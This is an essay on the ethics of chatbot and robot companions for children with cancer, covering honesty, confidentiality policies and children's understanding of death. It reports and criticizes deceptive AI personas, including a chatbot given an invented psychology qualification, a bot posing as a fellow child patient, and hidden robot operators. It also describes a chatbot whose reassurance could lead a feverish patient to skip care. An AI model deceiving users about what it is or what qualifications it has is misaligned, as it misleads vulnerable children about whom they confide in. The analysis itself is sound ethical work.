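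"Aoi", for older patients, was a university student working toward certification as a clinical psychologist. The instructions for her picture went further and called her "a mental health counselor for adolescents with cancer". She wore glasses and a cardigan and held a book to her chest.

These instructions don't prove that the chatbots deceived anyone. Developers often give a language model a role because this improves its tone, and a patient might never hear about Aoi's studies. The patients also knew they were talking to an AI, since it was described as one in the study's questionnaire. The risk is a false answer when somebody asks what the chatbot is. Kokoro had an instruction for questions about its name, but neither chatbot had one for "Are you a person?" or "Are you a real psychologist?" A model with only its role to go on could easily answer the second question in character. Thirty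 health professionals tested the chatbots beforehand, but nobody read the patients' conversations, so a false answer would have gone unnoticed.

The Aoi instructions did include one good rule about honesty, which barred the chatbot from promising to introduce "other counselors" or accepting physically impossible requests. Unfortunately, the word "other" implies that Aoi is a counselor too.

The fictional training may also have been unnecessary. Hasei and colleagues suggest that patients may open up to a chatbot because the chatbot isn't human and therefore doesn't judge them. If that is right, a companion could keep the name Aoi and the cardigan, introduce itself as a computer program, and still have the main advantage its developers hoped for.

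### The adult the child can't see

A teleoperated robot has the opposite problem, because it seems less capable than it is. A boy thinks he is talking to a toy, but an adult can hear, understand and remember what he says.

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, calls such concealment "hidden state deception" and considers it the most worrying kind of deception. He borrows the example of a robot that turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. The user relaxes because the robot appears to have stopped watching. A child may similarly confide in a toy bear, believing that it won't tell anyone. Danaher regards hidden state deception as a form of betrayal, but allows that a good enough purpose can sometimes justify it.

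He also proposes asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, and names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wooed Roxane through another man. The motives behind Huggable, the teddy bear in the Boston trial, are reassuring because a child life specialist was speaking for it. The motives behind Robin are mixed. Its operators are there to comfort the child, but Expper's chief executive told Golden that the company also collects data from each interaction, in compliance with American health privacy law, to help the robot work independently. Parents may accept both purposes, but they should be told about them.

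If a boy tells a robot voiced by a hidden operator that he has been sick all night, and asks it not to tell his mother, the operator ought to tell a nurse. He will then learn that his friend gave him away. The operator could have avoided this by introducing herself at the start. Researchers hide the operator to see how children respond to a robot rather than to a person. That can justify a single session if the parents agree beforehand and someone explains it to the child afterwards, but it is a poor reason to hide the operator on a ward every week.

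Children might still enjoy playing with a companion if they know a person is operating it. They happily talk to puppets even when they can see the puppeteer. A hospital could test this cheaply by introducing half the children to the operator first, then comparing how long each group plays and how much they talk.

### The case against pretending

The best-known argument against artificial companions concerns robot pets for lonely old people. Sparrow (2002), in *The march of the robot dogs*, argues in five steps:

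1. Robots don't feel or experience anything, so their affection is only an imitation.
2. People can love a robot as they would a real pet only if they believe, at least subconsciously, that it loves them back.
3. That belief is a delusion.
4. We have a duty to ourselves to see the world as it is. The duty may be weak, but it applies when a delusion leads us to spend time and energy on a worthless relationship.
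5. Designers who set out to encourage such relationships take part in the deception, and that is unethical.

The second step is the most doubtful. *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality* (Rodogno, 2016) compares feelings for robot pets with feelings about fiction. People cry when a film character dies without believing that a real person has died, and a nine-year-old who feels that "just a robot" has a personality may be doing something similar. *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena* (Coeckelbergh, 2018) makes a related point about magic shows, in which the performer and the audience create the illusion together. But both replies work only if the audience knows it is watching a performance. Sharkey and Sharkey point out that very young children are less likely to know this, and the studies of five-year-olds support them.

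Danaher challenges the first step. He argues that we judge other people's feelings by how they behave, so if a robot consistently behaves as though it cares, its affection is not deceptive merely because it comes from a robot. This is hard to accept in Robin's case, because we know its face turns sad when Expper's design has it mirror the patient's emotions. Danaher's test also requires consistency, and a robot that says it will miss a girl but doesn't know her a week later would fail it. Nor does his argument justify the story about the intravenous line, which concerns an event and not a feeling. He thinks robots should follow the same rules as people on false claims about the outside world, and we would not want a nurse to invent a childhood leukemia to calm a patient.

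The fourth step, that people have a duty to see the world accurately, fits children badly. A four-year-old has no such duty, and if she did, even a bedtime story about a talking rabbit could conflict with it. Sparrow thought that an interactive robot doll, used as a toy, raised no new ethical issue. He was worried about robots offered as a substitute for company, and a hospital companion can be used in either way. Adults still have a duty not to plant false beliefs in a child who trusts them.

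Sharkey and Sharkey offer a better argument for that situation because it is based on harm. A robot's looks and behavior can make a child believe that it cares about and understands her. She may then confide in it without knowing who will hear, or come to prefer a friend who always agrees. Adults may make the same mistake and trust the robot with decisions it can't handle.

A teddy bear also makes children believe it cares, but that comparison is a better defence of a robot companion's soft fur and sleepy eyes than of what it says. The child decides what the bear thinks, so the bear can't tell her anything she didn't already believe, and it has no connection to a company. A robot speaks words that somebody else chose and, unlike a puppet, keeps operating when nobody is near it.

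It is less clear how much harm to expect. In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, Bryson agreed with much of an earlier paper by the Sharkeys but thought they had exaggerated the danger. The Sharkeys accept that the risks to children from long-term robot company are speculative, since nobody could ethically raise children with only robots for friends. Some false statements could hurt a child within the hour, so we can object to particular ones without settling the question of long-term harm.

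### "Did it hurt you?"

A frightened four-year-old is about to have an intravenous line inserted. She has just watched Robin's cartoon, and she asks Robin whether it hurt. Answering "No, not a bit" might get her to put her arm on the pillow. But if the needle then hurts, she learns that Robin lies, and perhaps that the specialist beside it does too. She will need many more needles, so making one insertion easier isn't worth losing her trust.

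Robin could say, "I'm a robot, so needles can't hurt me. They can pinch when you're a kid. Do you want to squeeze somebody's hand?" The child may still think Robin is a little bit alive, and nobody needs to argue with her about it while the nurse is holding the needle.

Afterwards she may want to give Robin an injection with a toy syringe. Robin should play along and ask for a bandage, because the game lets her be in charge. But if she looks worried that she has really hurt Robin, the specialist should stop the game and tell her that Robin doesn't feel pain.

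### "Are you real?"

When a ten-year-old asks a companion whether it is real, he probably knows that he is talking to a machine. He may be asking whether somebody is controlling it, whether it is alive, or whether it truly likes him, or he may just be playing. A joke would suit play but wouldn't answer any of the three questions, so the companion should answer seriously when his meaning is unclear. If he was playing, a serious answer would only briefly interrupt the game.

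When a child asks whether a companion is real, the right answer depends on whether software or a person is choosing its words. A generative companion could say, "I'm a computer program. I'm not alive, and nobody is typing this." If an operator is speaking through a robot, that would be a lie, and so would "I'm just a robot". The operator should say something like, "The robot is a machine, but I'm a grown-up called Ana, and I'm helping it talk. I can hear you."

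If a child asks whether the companion likes them, it needs to be truthful without being cold. Gabbo failed at this when it answered a five-year-old's "I love you" with a reminder to follow the guidelines. A better reply would be, "That's a kind thing to say. I'm a robot, so I can't love you back the way your dad does. Shall we show him your drawing?"

### A listener who seems qualified

A 15-year-old girl is at home between rounds of chemotherapy. She knows Aoi is an AI but has gathered that it trained in psychology and works with cancer patients. One night she writes that she feels shivery and scared. Aoi replies that anxiety often feels like that and suggests slow breathing. She goes to bed without taking her temperature, although a fever during chemotherapy can mean an infection that needs treatment within hours.

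Any chatbot could make this mistake, but the invented training makes it more dangerous because it gives the child a reason not to check with anyone else. When someone has a qualification, a patient can assume that somebody has examined her, supervises her and can stop her from practicing. None of that is true of Aoi, even though a language model may well know more psychology than a real student. A companion can truthfully say what it is and who set it up: "I'm a computer program. Your hospital set me up, but I'm not a nurse or a psychologist. If you feel shivery, wake your mum and ring the ward now."

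### Which fictions to allow

To judge a fiction, adults can ask what the child would do differently if she learned it wasn't true. She would do nothing differently if she learned that Robin's favorite animal wasn't the chicken, but she might have called the ward if she had learned that Aoi had no training.

A companion can therefore have a name, a silly voice, favorite foods and a home among the stars, whatever the child's age. It can also join in pretend play that the child starts, including play with imaginary presents.

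A companion can look pleased when a child wins a game, but it shouldn't tell her that it was lonely overnight, because a young child may believe this and feel responsible. It can show a character having a scan or a needle if it makes clear that this is a story and is accurate about what hurts. For children under about six, an adult should be there to say which parts are pretend.

Some claims should be off limits however much they comfort the child. A companion must never claim to be human, to have a professional qualification, or to have had the child's illness or treatment. It must never say or imply that nobody else can hear when somebody can. It must not promise to always be there, because a server can fail, a contract can end or a battery can run out. Staff can keep a promise such as "I'm here until four o'clock today", but not "I'll always be here for you". It is harder to decide what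 a companion may say about whether the child will get better, but it must never invent a recovery.

When a child sincerely asks what the companion is, it should tell her in its first sentence that it is a machine, and then say whether a person is helping it talk. It should use words she knows and go back to the game if she wants to. If she asks again or seems upset, it should fetch an adult, because she may be asking about something else.

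Someone has to write these answers for a scripted companion before the first visit. A generative companion's instructions should state them outright. Testers should ask the question in many ways, including in the middle of a story and after an hour of friendly talk, when the model is most likely to stay in character. Robin needs more than one answer because control can pass from software to a human operator during a visit. An operator who takes over after a child has asked should tell her that a person is now in control.

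## Confiding in a chatbot and who may read it

A child who trusts a companion may tell it things she has told nobody else, for example that her back hurts or that she lies awake frightened. What she says will depend on who she thinks is listening, so the adults responsible for her need to decide in advance who will learn of it.

### Why ill children keep quiet

Zhukovsky, Rozmus and colleagues (2021), in *Symptom and Illness Experience for English and Spanish-Speaking Children with Advanced Cancer*, interviewed ten patients aged 7 to 18 and, separately, a parent of each. The mother of a ten-year-old boy thought he had hidden how badly he was hurting because he didn't want to seem different. A nine-year-old girl said she tried to help whenever her mother was upset. Zhukovsky and colleagues cautiously suggest that children hold back symptoms partly to protect their parents, but ten families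 can't show how common this is. Some parents were hiding things too; one mother had not told her son how severe his illness was.

*Cultural influences on coping among Chinese children aged 7–14 undergoing chemotherapy* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accounts from 22 children with blood cancers. Several said their parents had encouraged them to be brave, and they kept their fear to themselves. One eight-year-old knew the treatment had cost over ¥200,000 and that the family still had at least ¥50,000 to pay. A child who knows this may well decide not to mention a new pain.

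Children also worry about what will happen if they speak up. According to *Parental Experiences of Adolescent Cancer-Related Pain*, teenagers with cancer under-report pain because they expect adults to restrict their activities or not to take them seriously. In *'That's what makes me better'*, a 17-year-old with arthritis sometimes hid pain from his physiotherapist because she would give him "loads of exercises". *From the Child's Word to Clinical Intervention* adds two more reasons for hiding symptoms, the wish to be a "good patient" and the belief that symptoms improve the chance of a cure. Parents sometimes help hide pain, and *Regional anesthesia for pain control in children with solid tumors* mentions families who kept it from staff because they feared the procedures that might follow.

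A chatbot helps with some of these reasons more than others. A girl who wants to spare her mother can confide in it without seeing her mother get upset. It helps the boy with arthritis less, because he wants to avoid the exercises and will have to do them anyway if the chatbot passes on what he said.

Children may also assume that a machine keeps secrets, but whether it does depends entirely on how adults have set it up.

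### Five patients in Okayama

The chatbots Kokoro and Aoi, whose invented training the previous section criticized, come from the first study of generative chatbots as psychological support for young cancer patients. Hasei and colleagues ran them on GPT-4 through the Japanese messaging app LINE. Beforehand, 30 health professionals played patients for two weeks to a month. Two doctors specializing in pediatric psychosomatic medicine then refined the replies, and each patient's doctor checked the finished chatbot.

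The chatbots could use only the last four exchanges of a conversation, because the software dropped older ones to stay within the model's limits. If a girl mentioned a new pain and then chatted about school for a few minutes, the software would no longer pass her message about the pain to the model. Newer models can take in far more text, so this limit is easy to remove.

Five patients from three hospitals took part.

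| Age | Diagnosis | Time in treatment | Use of the chatbot | Typical session | Found some things easier to tell it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 or in 20s | Ewing sarcoma | Under a year | Every 2–3 days for two weeks | 10 minutes | Yes |
| 19 or in 20s | Leukemia | Under a year | Every 2–3 days for two weeks | 5 minutes | Yes |
| 13–15 | Leukemia | Under a week | Once | 15 minutes | Yes |
| 19 or in 20s | Osteosarcoma | Under six months | Every 2–3 days for one week | 15 minutes | No |
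| 16–18 | Leukemia | Under a month | Once a week for two to four weeks | 10 minutes | Yes |

At most two of the patients were minors, and none was under 13. The youngest used the chatbot only once, because she began intensive treatment the next day. She was also the only patient young enough for Kokoro, the version for younger patients, so the study's evidence about Kokoro in patients comes from her single 15-minute session.

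Each patient answered one question about anxiety and one about stress, rating each from 0 to 10, before using the chatbot and about two weeks after the last session. The ratings fell in four patients. The youngest began at 1 and stayed there, which Hasei and colleagues interpret as a sign that the chatbot helped her stay stable, though one short session could hardly show that. The study had no control group. Two of the five patients had only just started treatment, and the shock of a diagnosis may ease on its own. Hasei and colleagues accept that they can't attribute the improvement to the chatbot and that five patients are too few for meaningful statistics, yet they call the reductions "significant" in their abstract.

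The article describes the finding about confiding in three different ways. In the results, four patients felt more comfortable discussing some topics with the chatbot than with other people. In the abstract, they had disclosed concerns to it that they hadn't shared with health care providers. In the discussion, they had topics they could discuss only with the AI. These claims differ because a patient may find something easier to tell a chatbot and still tell her doctor. The version in the results is the weakest and therefore the safest to rely on. Some patients also said that the chatbot had made them more comfortable seeking support from family or staff. If a larger study confirmed this, it would be a better reason to offer a chatbot than the lower anxiety scores.

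Specialists read the chatbot's conversations during testing but, to protect patients' privacy, stopped when patients began using it. If a message suggested severe distress or suicidal thoughts, the chatbot was to direct the patient to a doctor or crisis service. Hasei and colleagues call this "escalation", but they describe no alert to staff, so patients still had to seek help themselves. Because nobody knows what the patients told the chatbot, the study can't show whether it replied well to anything serious, or whether someone mentioned a symptom that needed treatment.

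The ethics committee waived written consent from patients and guardians, partly on the grounds that the study handled no personally identifiable information. That reason is doubtful for open conversation, because a 14-year-old writing about her illness may easily name her school, her doctor and her best friend.

### A chatbot that passes the story on

*Enhancing Pediatric Communication* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes ARCH, a generative chatbot designed to help children communicate with their parents. The researchers began the design work with 12 children with cancer and one parent of each. The children were 9 to 12 years old, and nine of them were 11. In sessions of about an hour, each child looked at comic strips, including one about a patient who hides his pain so his parents won't worry. The child then drew a "Buddy" who could help and described what children would talk about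 with it.

Many of the children imagined Buddy as a friend who would be safe to tell secrets. Their parents wanted Buddy to report how the child was feeling, and most of them saw that this conflicted with keeping secrets. One parent wanted to hear everything but said in the same answer that children need somewhere confidential. Another proposed giving Buddy parents of its own, who could speak to the child's parents, as happens when one child confides in another. An 11-year-old boy suggested that his Buddy, a candle, would have the same problem as the child, and they would each tell their parents at the same time.

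ARCH consists of a Child Bot, which talks to the child, and an Expert Bot, which talks to the parent. The Child Bot presents itself as another child with cancer, a fiction the previous section ruled out. It describes a worry of its own, such as not telling its parents about a stomach ache, asks whether anything similar has happened to the child, and helps look for a solution. At the end it turns the child's experience into a story and asks to share it with others under a different name. If the child agrees, the Expert Bot presents a disguised version to the parent, asks what the parent would do, and offers advice. If the child says no, the parent gets the Child Bot's own story instead.

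No family has used the finished system in a study. Seo and colleagues had 15 professionals in the United States and Korea, mostly psychologists, therapists and social workers, play a child for 10 to 15 minutes and then that child's parent. They liked the idea of a nonjudgmental outlet and expected the conversations to help them assess families. One psychologist pointed out that a child who has never mentioned a stomach ache needs different help from a child who mentioned one and regretted it. In the second case, the parent may need the help. But a play therapist warned that if a child discovered that a counselor knew what they had told the chatbot, the child would feel monitored and stop talking freely.

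### Whether a story about one child can be anonymous

Changing a name protects someone when the reader can't tell which of many people the story is about. But a parent using ARCH has one child in mind, and the Expert Bot finds the story by that child's name and age. If the bot then describes a boy who hides his headaches from his mother, she will quickly recognise her son, even under a different name.

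The disguise works only while the mother doesn't know where the stories come from. Seo and colleagues envisaged introducing the Expert Bot as part of an educational program for parents, which might keep her from guessing for a while. But she would have to consent to her son's use of the Child Bot, and she couldn't properly consent without knowing what happens to his words.

Mixing stock stories with the boy's own could give him some cover. Suppose his mother thinks there is a 20% chance that he is hiding pain. Half of the stories she sees are his and half are stock, and a quarter of the stock stories are about hidden pain. His own stories are about hidden pain only if he is hiding it. She would see a story about hidden pain with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 if he is hiding it, and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 if he isn't. After seeing one, she should put the chance that he is hiding pain at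 0.2 × 0.625 ÷ (0.2 × 0.625 + 0.8 × 0.125), or about 56%. He can still plausibly deny it, but she doesn't know whether to ring the ward. With fewer stock stories she would learn more and he would have less cover, so the system can't give her reliable information about him while keeping him anonymous.

ARCH as designed hides a child's refusal less well than this, because it uses the stock story only when a child has refused to share or has nothing to tell. A parent who recognizes the story may conclude that the child refused.

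The disguise also removes medical information. The Expert Bot may change a headache into a stomach ache and keep only the child's reason for not telling anyone. Four of the 12 children in the design sessions had brain tumors, and for them a new headache could need urgent attention.

It is also unclear what the child has agreed to. A ten-year-old who lets the chatbot share her story "with others" may picture other children with cancer rather than her mother. Seo and colleagues later propose letting children choose which topics to share, and argue that this would protect privacy while still giving parents and clinicians essential information. That is true only if children choose to share that information, and many use the chatbot because they don't want to share it.

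### What families say they want

For *Trust, Transparency, and Acceptability of Artificial Intelligence-Powered Communication Tools in Cancer* (2026), Sisk, Bereitschaft and colleagues held seven focus groups with 19 parents of children with cancer and 16 adolescents and young adults who had cancer. The groups discussed AI tools for communication in cancer care generally, not just chatbots to confide in. Participants' trust depended largely on the people behind a tool and on what happened to its data. They also talked about being told when AI was in use and being able to opt out, although some were resigned to its use.

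Parents were more open to the tools than adolescents were, and more ambivalent about transparency and risk. Hospitals that ask only parents may therefore overlook discomfort among the patients who would be confiding in the chatbot. In another set of focus groups, reported in *Children and adolescents' views on artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare*, participants wanted to know whether their care involved AI, and adolescents considered mental health especially sensitive. Young adult survivors interviewed for *Exploring young adult cancer survivors' perspectives on generative AI chatbots* named privacy as one of the main barriers to using a chatbot for their symptoms.

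Research on families in general, not specifically those with an ill child, gives more detail about what parents want to read. In *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026), most parents wanted the option of full transcripts, especially for younger children. Parents of older children mentioned transcripts less and preferred alerts about worrying messages. Some expected to monitor less as their child grew up, so that a teenager could ask for help without fearing constant review. The experts in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) feared that constant oversight would destroy the openness that made a companion useful, and didn't think parents should see every disclosure.

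Reading transcripts may not tell parents what they most need to know. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compared posts by parents and teenagers on Reddit. Parents supervised mainly by checking chat logs or noticing late-night use, and both methods pick up conspicuous things, such as sexual messages. A teenager's reliance on a companion for comfort is less obvious. A boy on chemotherapy might exchange two hundred friendly messages about football with a companion, and his mother could skim them all without noticing that he writes at three every morning.

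### Robots that ask about anxiety

A child can also reveal feelings because a robot asks about them. In Seville, Haru gave 81 children with cancer a questionnaire about how anxious they felt at that moment. Huang and colleagues cite the study, whose title describes the screening as autonomous, but they don't report its results. *Robotising Psychometrics* (2024) describes a similar use outside hospital, in which a scripted NAO robot took children aged 8 to 13 through 13 statements about their mood and another 25 about anxiety, panic and low spirits. It waited five or six seconds after each statement before moving on. Such a robot asks every child the same thing in the same voice, which is useful for measurement. But if a child began to cry at a statement about low mood, the script would continue unless an adult stopped it.

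Screening is worth doing only if somebody helps the children who score high. According to Huang and colleagues, such studies usually reduce a session to one anonymized score, and anonymization also prevents anyone from linking a child's visits. Anonymity protects children in a research dataset, but a ward psychologist who saw a very high score would not know which child was terrified. A hospital that uses a robot for care has to keep the name with the score and tell the child so. Honda expects a large increase in assessments in Seville, which would also require enough psychologists to see the children identified.

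Haru is both an examiner and a playmate, which makes it harder for a child to know when she is giving information to the hospital. Besides reading faces and voices, it can connect to a sensor on the child's wrist, according to Honda. Huang and colleagues want future robots to record hesitations, gaze and expression continuously to learn what helps each child. A boy who tells Haru he is fine may then reveal the opposite without choosing to, because he can't control his expression as easily as he can decline to answer a question.

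### Four policies

A hospital could give parents access to everything the child writes or says, or restrict access to named clinicians. It could have software summarize the conversations, perhaps weekly, and send the summaries to parents or staff. Or it could keep conversations confidential with stated exceptions. Nobody on the ward or in the family would routinely read them, but certain disclosures would go to a named adult, and the child would know beforehand which ones.

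Seo and colleagues used something close to the last policy in their own research. They protected what children told them in the design sessions and planned to notify health care providers of anything that suggested a risk to a child's well-being or safety, but nothing did.

### A pain she hasn't mentioned

A nine-year-old girl with leukemia tells a chatbot that her back has hurt for a week. She hasn't told her mother, who cried the last time something hurt.

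If her mother has full access to the conversations, she may find the message that evening and get the pain treated. She will also read why her daughter kept quiet, and the girl will learn that telling the chatbot makes her mother cry too. If only clinicians have access, a nurse can gently ask whether anything hurts, but only if someone reads the conversations, even on a Sunday. A summary might include that she "mentioned some aches" but omit that the pain has lasted a week.

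If the hospital keeps conversations confidential, new or lasting pain should be among the exceptions. The chatbot can offer to let a child tell the nurse herself, then tell the nurse the same day if she doesn't. A child who knows this rule might not mention her pain. But if the chatbot kept her pain secret, she could be worse off than if she had said nothing, because she might believe that she had told someone and that help was coming.

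### A secret about sex

A 16-year-old girl on chemotherapy tells a chatbot that she has slept with her boyfriend and is worried she might be pregnant. Hasei and colleagues cite earlier research finding that clinicians rarely raised puberty and sexuality and that adolescents were too embarrassed to ask, so this may be the first time she has mentioned it.

Full parental access to chatbot conversations would be the worst policy for a girl with cancer who wants to ask about contraception, because she won't ask if she knows her parents can read the conversation. Sending them a summary is hardly better, since even "asked about contraception" would reveal her secret. But complete secrecy could be dangerous, because some cancer drugs can seriously harm a fetus. Her doctor or nurse needs to know quickly, though the chatbot doesn't need to tell her parents.

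The list of exceptions therefore has to specify both what will be passed on and who will be told. In this case, the person told should be a clinician, who can talk to her alone and find out whether she is safe and whether anyone pressured her. The law where she lives determines how far the clinician may keep the matter from her parents. If a boy of the same age only wants to know whether treatment will affect his chances of having children, the chatbot can suggest whom to ask and need not tell anyone about his question.

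### Violence at home

An eight-year-old boy writes that his stepfather hits him when he vomits up his tablets.

Parents should never receive this message first. If parents have full access, the stepfather may be the one who reads it, and he could punish the boy or make him take it back. A summary sent home creates the same danger, as would ARCH if it showed the family a story about a boy called Sam who is afraid of his uncle. Even a summary for staff could be harmful if the software turned "he hits me" into "some tension at home".

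Clinician-only access works if a trained person reads the message soon. Under confidentiality with exceptions, the system should send the message straight to that person, in the boy's own words. The chatbot shouldn't investigate, because repeated or leading questions can confuse a young child and make his later account less reliable. It should say that it is glad he told somebody and that an adult from the hospital will talk to him. That adult should speak to him before anyone accuses his stepfather, because he may have been describing a film.

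### Afraid of dying

A ten-year-old girl can't sleep and writes that she thinks she is going to die. She asks the chatbot not to tell her mum.

Her mother could be the best person to know, but she could also be the one the girl is trying hardest to protect. If she reads what the girl said in a log the next day, they may finally talk, or she may be too shocked to say anything and the girl may conclude that she was right to hide it. Clinician-only access lets a psychologist or child life specialist prepare both of them, but it could also leave the mother out of the most important conversation of her daughter's illness. A summary such as "has been worrying about her illness" lets the mother raise the subject without seeing the girl's exact words. Summaries work best in cases like this one, although a busy parent could as easily conclude from one that nothing much is wrong.

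Wanting to die should count as an exception to confidentiality because the child may be in danger. Fear of dying should not automatically count, since a child with cancer who fears death may simply have understood her situation. The chatbot can ask whether she would like help telling her mother, perhaps with a nurse there. If she says no, it can still offer to call someone to sit with her. A nurse who comes needs to know only that the girl is awake and frightened, and the girl can decide how much more to say.

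### The cost of stating the exceptions

Across these cases, confidentiality with stated exceptions works best. It keeps the stepfather from reading the boy's message, gets the back pain treated, and gives the 16-year-old a reason to ask. But it has two serious weaknesses.

Children who know the exceptions may avoid the topics they cover. The boy might never mention his stepfather if a nurse had told him that the chatbot reports such things. A hospital could promise secrecy and break the promise when it matters, but that would mean lying to a patient about his own care. The lie might well work once, and a single disclosure may be enough to protect him. But he will be in treatment for two years, children on a ward talk to one another, and a child whom adults have already deceived may not tell the next person. None of the studies described here compared what children disclose under different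 rules, so nobody can say how many disclosures are lost when children are told the exceptions. A hospital could learn something by counting how often children report pain to nurses before and after it introduces a chatbot with stated exceptions.

If nobody reads the conversations, the chatbot's mistakes go unnoticed, as in Okayama. Software that looks for exceptions will miss some, and the chatbot may give bad advice about something not on the list. Someone outside the child's care team should therefore read a random sample, with names removed where possible, and act on anything dangerous. The child has to know about these checks as well, because they make "nobody will read this" untrue.

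### What to tell the child beforehand

A nurse or child life specialist the child knows should explain the rules in person before the first conversation. They could tell a nine-year-old: "This is a computer program. Your mum and dad won't read what you write. If you write that something hurts, that somebody is hurting you, or that you want to hurt yourself, it will tell me or another nurse, and one of us will come and talk to you. Somebody at the hospital also reads a few chats to check that the program is working as it should."

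She should then ask the child to explain it back, as Seo and colleagues did with their comic strips. If he says "so it's secret", they need to go over it again. A child too young to follow the rules, as most children under about six will be, should talk to a generative chatbot only with an adult beside him, so that he can see who is listening.

The explanation has to cover everything the system collects. If a robot reads faces or a wristband measures the child's pulse, the specialist should say so and show how to turn it off. If the company can see the conversations, the child and the parents should know that too. The specialist should also explain that a parent could read the conversations on the child's phone, even if the hospital promises not to show them to parents.

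Assent means little unless the child can refuse. Children should be able to say no, or stop later, without losing anything else, including visits from a robot that doesn't record them. Parents need their own explanation, because they are consenting to a system that may hold information about their child that they don't have. Some will refuse, as they are entitled to, and it is better to find that out at the start than after their child has confided in the system for a month.

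If the rules change, the new ones should apply only to new conversations. The question of who may read these conversations is most painful when a child dies and her parents ask to see what she wrote. They may long for any words of hers, but she may have written some of them because she believed her parents would never see them. Staff could ask an older child in advance, during a general conversation about what to keep and what to delete, whether she would like her family to have anything.

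## What seriously ill children understand about death

A child who hides her fear of dying from her parents must know something about death, but adults can easily misjudge how much. She may know that dead people never come back without knowing that her own cancer is incurable. Or she may have worked out that her drugs have stopped working and still wonder how people breathe after they are buried. An adult needs to find out what she has understood before answering her.

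### The parts of the concept

Psychologists divide a mature concept of death into parts that children can learn separately. *Children's understanding of death* (Speece and Brent, 1984) reviews the research on three of them. Irreversibility means that a dead person can't come back to life. Nonfunctionality means that all the body's functions, such as breathing, eating and feeling, have stopped. Universality means that all living things die. Speece and Brent concluded that most healthy children in modern urban-industrial societies come to understand all three between the ages of five and seven.

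Later researchers usually add causality, the understanding that people die because their bodies break down. Causality matters especially to sick children, who may have another explanation. According to the American Cancer Society's *Helping Your Child Adjust to a Cancer Diagnosis*, revised in July 2026, school-age children may worry that they caused their own cancer. A child who believes this could also believe that he will die as a punishment, and adults can correct him only if they find out that he thinks so.

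The ages are only approximate. Bates and Kearney's review of what dying children understand, *Understanding death with limited experience in life*, gives later ages than Speece and Brent's. As quoted in Mind Hacks' *What do children know of their own mortality?* (2015), it puts partial understanding of the first three parts at five to seven, and a fuller understanding that includes causality at around ten. Most children have some idea by six that they themselves will die, and a more complete one between eight and eleven.

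Miller, Rosengren and Gutiérrez (2014) give earlier ages, reporting a consensus among cognitive researchers that children begin to grasp the parts of the concept of death at about three and a half and have a fairly sophisticated understanding by five. Much of the difference in reported ages comes from the questions researchers ask. Even children under five do well when asked about a dead plant, which is easier to think about calmly than a dead grandmother.

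Children can also understand that death is final and still expect to avoid it. Kastenbaum's *Children and Adolescents' Understanding of Death* describes a 1948 study by the Hungarian psychologist Maria Nagy. The five- to nine-year-olds she studied knew that death is permanent, but some thought a clever or lucky person could escape it. A seven-year-old with leukemia who thinks this way might take "be brave and you'll beat it" literally and blame himself if he relapses.

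Explaining death may make it less frightening. In an Australian study that Miller and colleagues describe, children aged about six who understood the biology of death better were less afraid of it, even after the researchers allowed for age and general anxiety. The researchers couldn't establish whether the better understanding or the lower fear came first, and fear may also make it harder for a child to think about the questions.

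### Whether illness teaches it sooner

Kastenbaum writes that children with life-threatening conditions often understand death better than their age would suggest. One likely reason, according to *Children's ideas and understanding of death*, a guide for parents from the British children's cancer charity CCLG, is that children treated in hospital may well have known other children who died. The guide adds that a child can know she is dying and still talk about her hopes for the future. An adult therefore can't assume that a child planning a birthday party doesn't know she is dying.

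Young patients learn the language of their illness early. *Children's Understanding of Their Illness* reports that children with cancer aged five and over could sort words such as "remission" and "relapse" into good and bad. They waited anxiously for the results of bone marrow tests, which mattered more to them than how they felt. But one five-year-old knew the routine of treatment without understanding what it was for. After finishing her chemotherapy, she asked when her healthy sister would be coming for hers.

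This is good evidence that illness teaches children about cancer, but weaker evidence that it teaches them about death. Experience of a death doesn't always help, either. In *Research on the development of the concept of death in children*, Liu and Liu (2024) interviewed 114 Chinese kindergarten children aged five and six. Experience of a death was negatively related to their understanding of irreversibility (coefficient −0.33). If the scoring worked as described, the children who had encountered a death understood its permanence less well, perhaps because adults had told some of them comforting stories.

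Researchers have seldom asked ill children what they understand about death. *Children's understanding of dying and death* cites a 2015 survey of 758 people from 52 countries who worked in pediatric palliative care, which aims at comfort and quality of life for children with life-threatening illnesses. Respondents ranked "understand death and dying" first among 70 possible research topics.

### How children with leukemia learned their prognosis

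The best-known study of what dying children know is by an anthropologist who spent months among them. Bluebond-Langner (1978), in *The Private Worlds of Dying Children*, observed children aged three to nine with leukemia on an American hospital ward in the 1970s. Adults there avoided telling them that they were likely to die, and many found out anyway. Greenham and Lohmann (1982), in *Children Facing Death*, summarize the five stages she described:

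1. The child learns that she has a serious illness. She collects facts about drugs and their side effects, and shows people her wounds.
2. She goes into remission and connects the drugs with getting better. When she relapses, adults start to answer fewer of her questions, and she notices which subjects they avoid.
3. She understands what the various procedures are for. As relapses and complications mount up, she feels less well and sees that she is different from other children.
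4. She comes to think of herself as always ill. She recognizes the cycle of relapse and remission, and realizes that the drugs don't work for as long as they should.
5. She hears that another child has died. She realizes that the cycle ends, that there are only so many drugs, and that she may die too.

Children moved through these stages by experiencing the illness, and age and intelligence made little difference. Some three- and four-year-olds of average intelligence knew more about their prognosis than very bright nine-year-olds who were still in their first remission. A few words could move a child from the fourth stage to the last, because she needed only the news of a death.

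CCLG's guide for parents includes a conversation that follows this pattern. A father told his ten-year-old son that a friend had died during a bone marrow transplant. The son replied, "I'm not even going to get to transplant am I?" and asked whether he was going to die. His father talked with him about how a body stops working, and explained that everybody dies but that the boy might die sooner than others.

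Far more children with leukemia died in the 1970s than now, so when children on Bluebond-Langner's ward concluded from another child's death that they would die too, they were often right. Today a girl in her first remission from acute lymphoblastic leukemia will very probably survive. If the boy in the next room dies, she may wrongly reach the same conclusion, and an adult who avoids the subject leaves her believing it. Adults therefore have reason to talk about death with children who are likely to live, as well as with those who are dying.

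### Mutual pretense

The sociologists Glaser and Strauss described four situations between dying adults and the people around them. In closed awareness, the patient doesn't know they are dying. In suspected awareness, the patient has begun to guess. In mutual pretense, everyone knows but acts as though they don't. In open awareness, everyone knows and can say so. Bluebond-Langner found that mutual pretense was common even among young children. Adults asked a child what she wanted for Christmas, and she talked about what she would be when she grew up, though both knew she would probably not live to see either.

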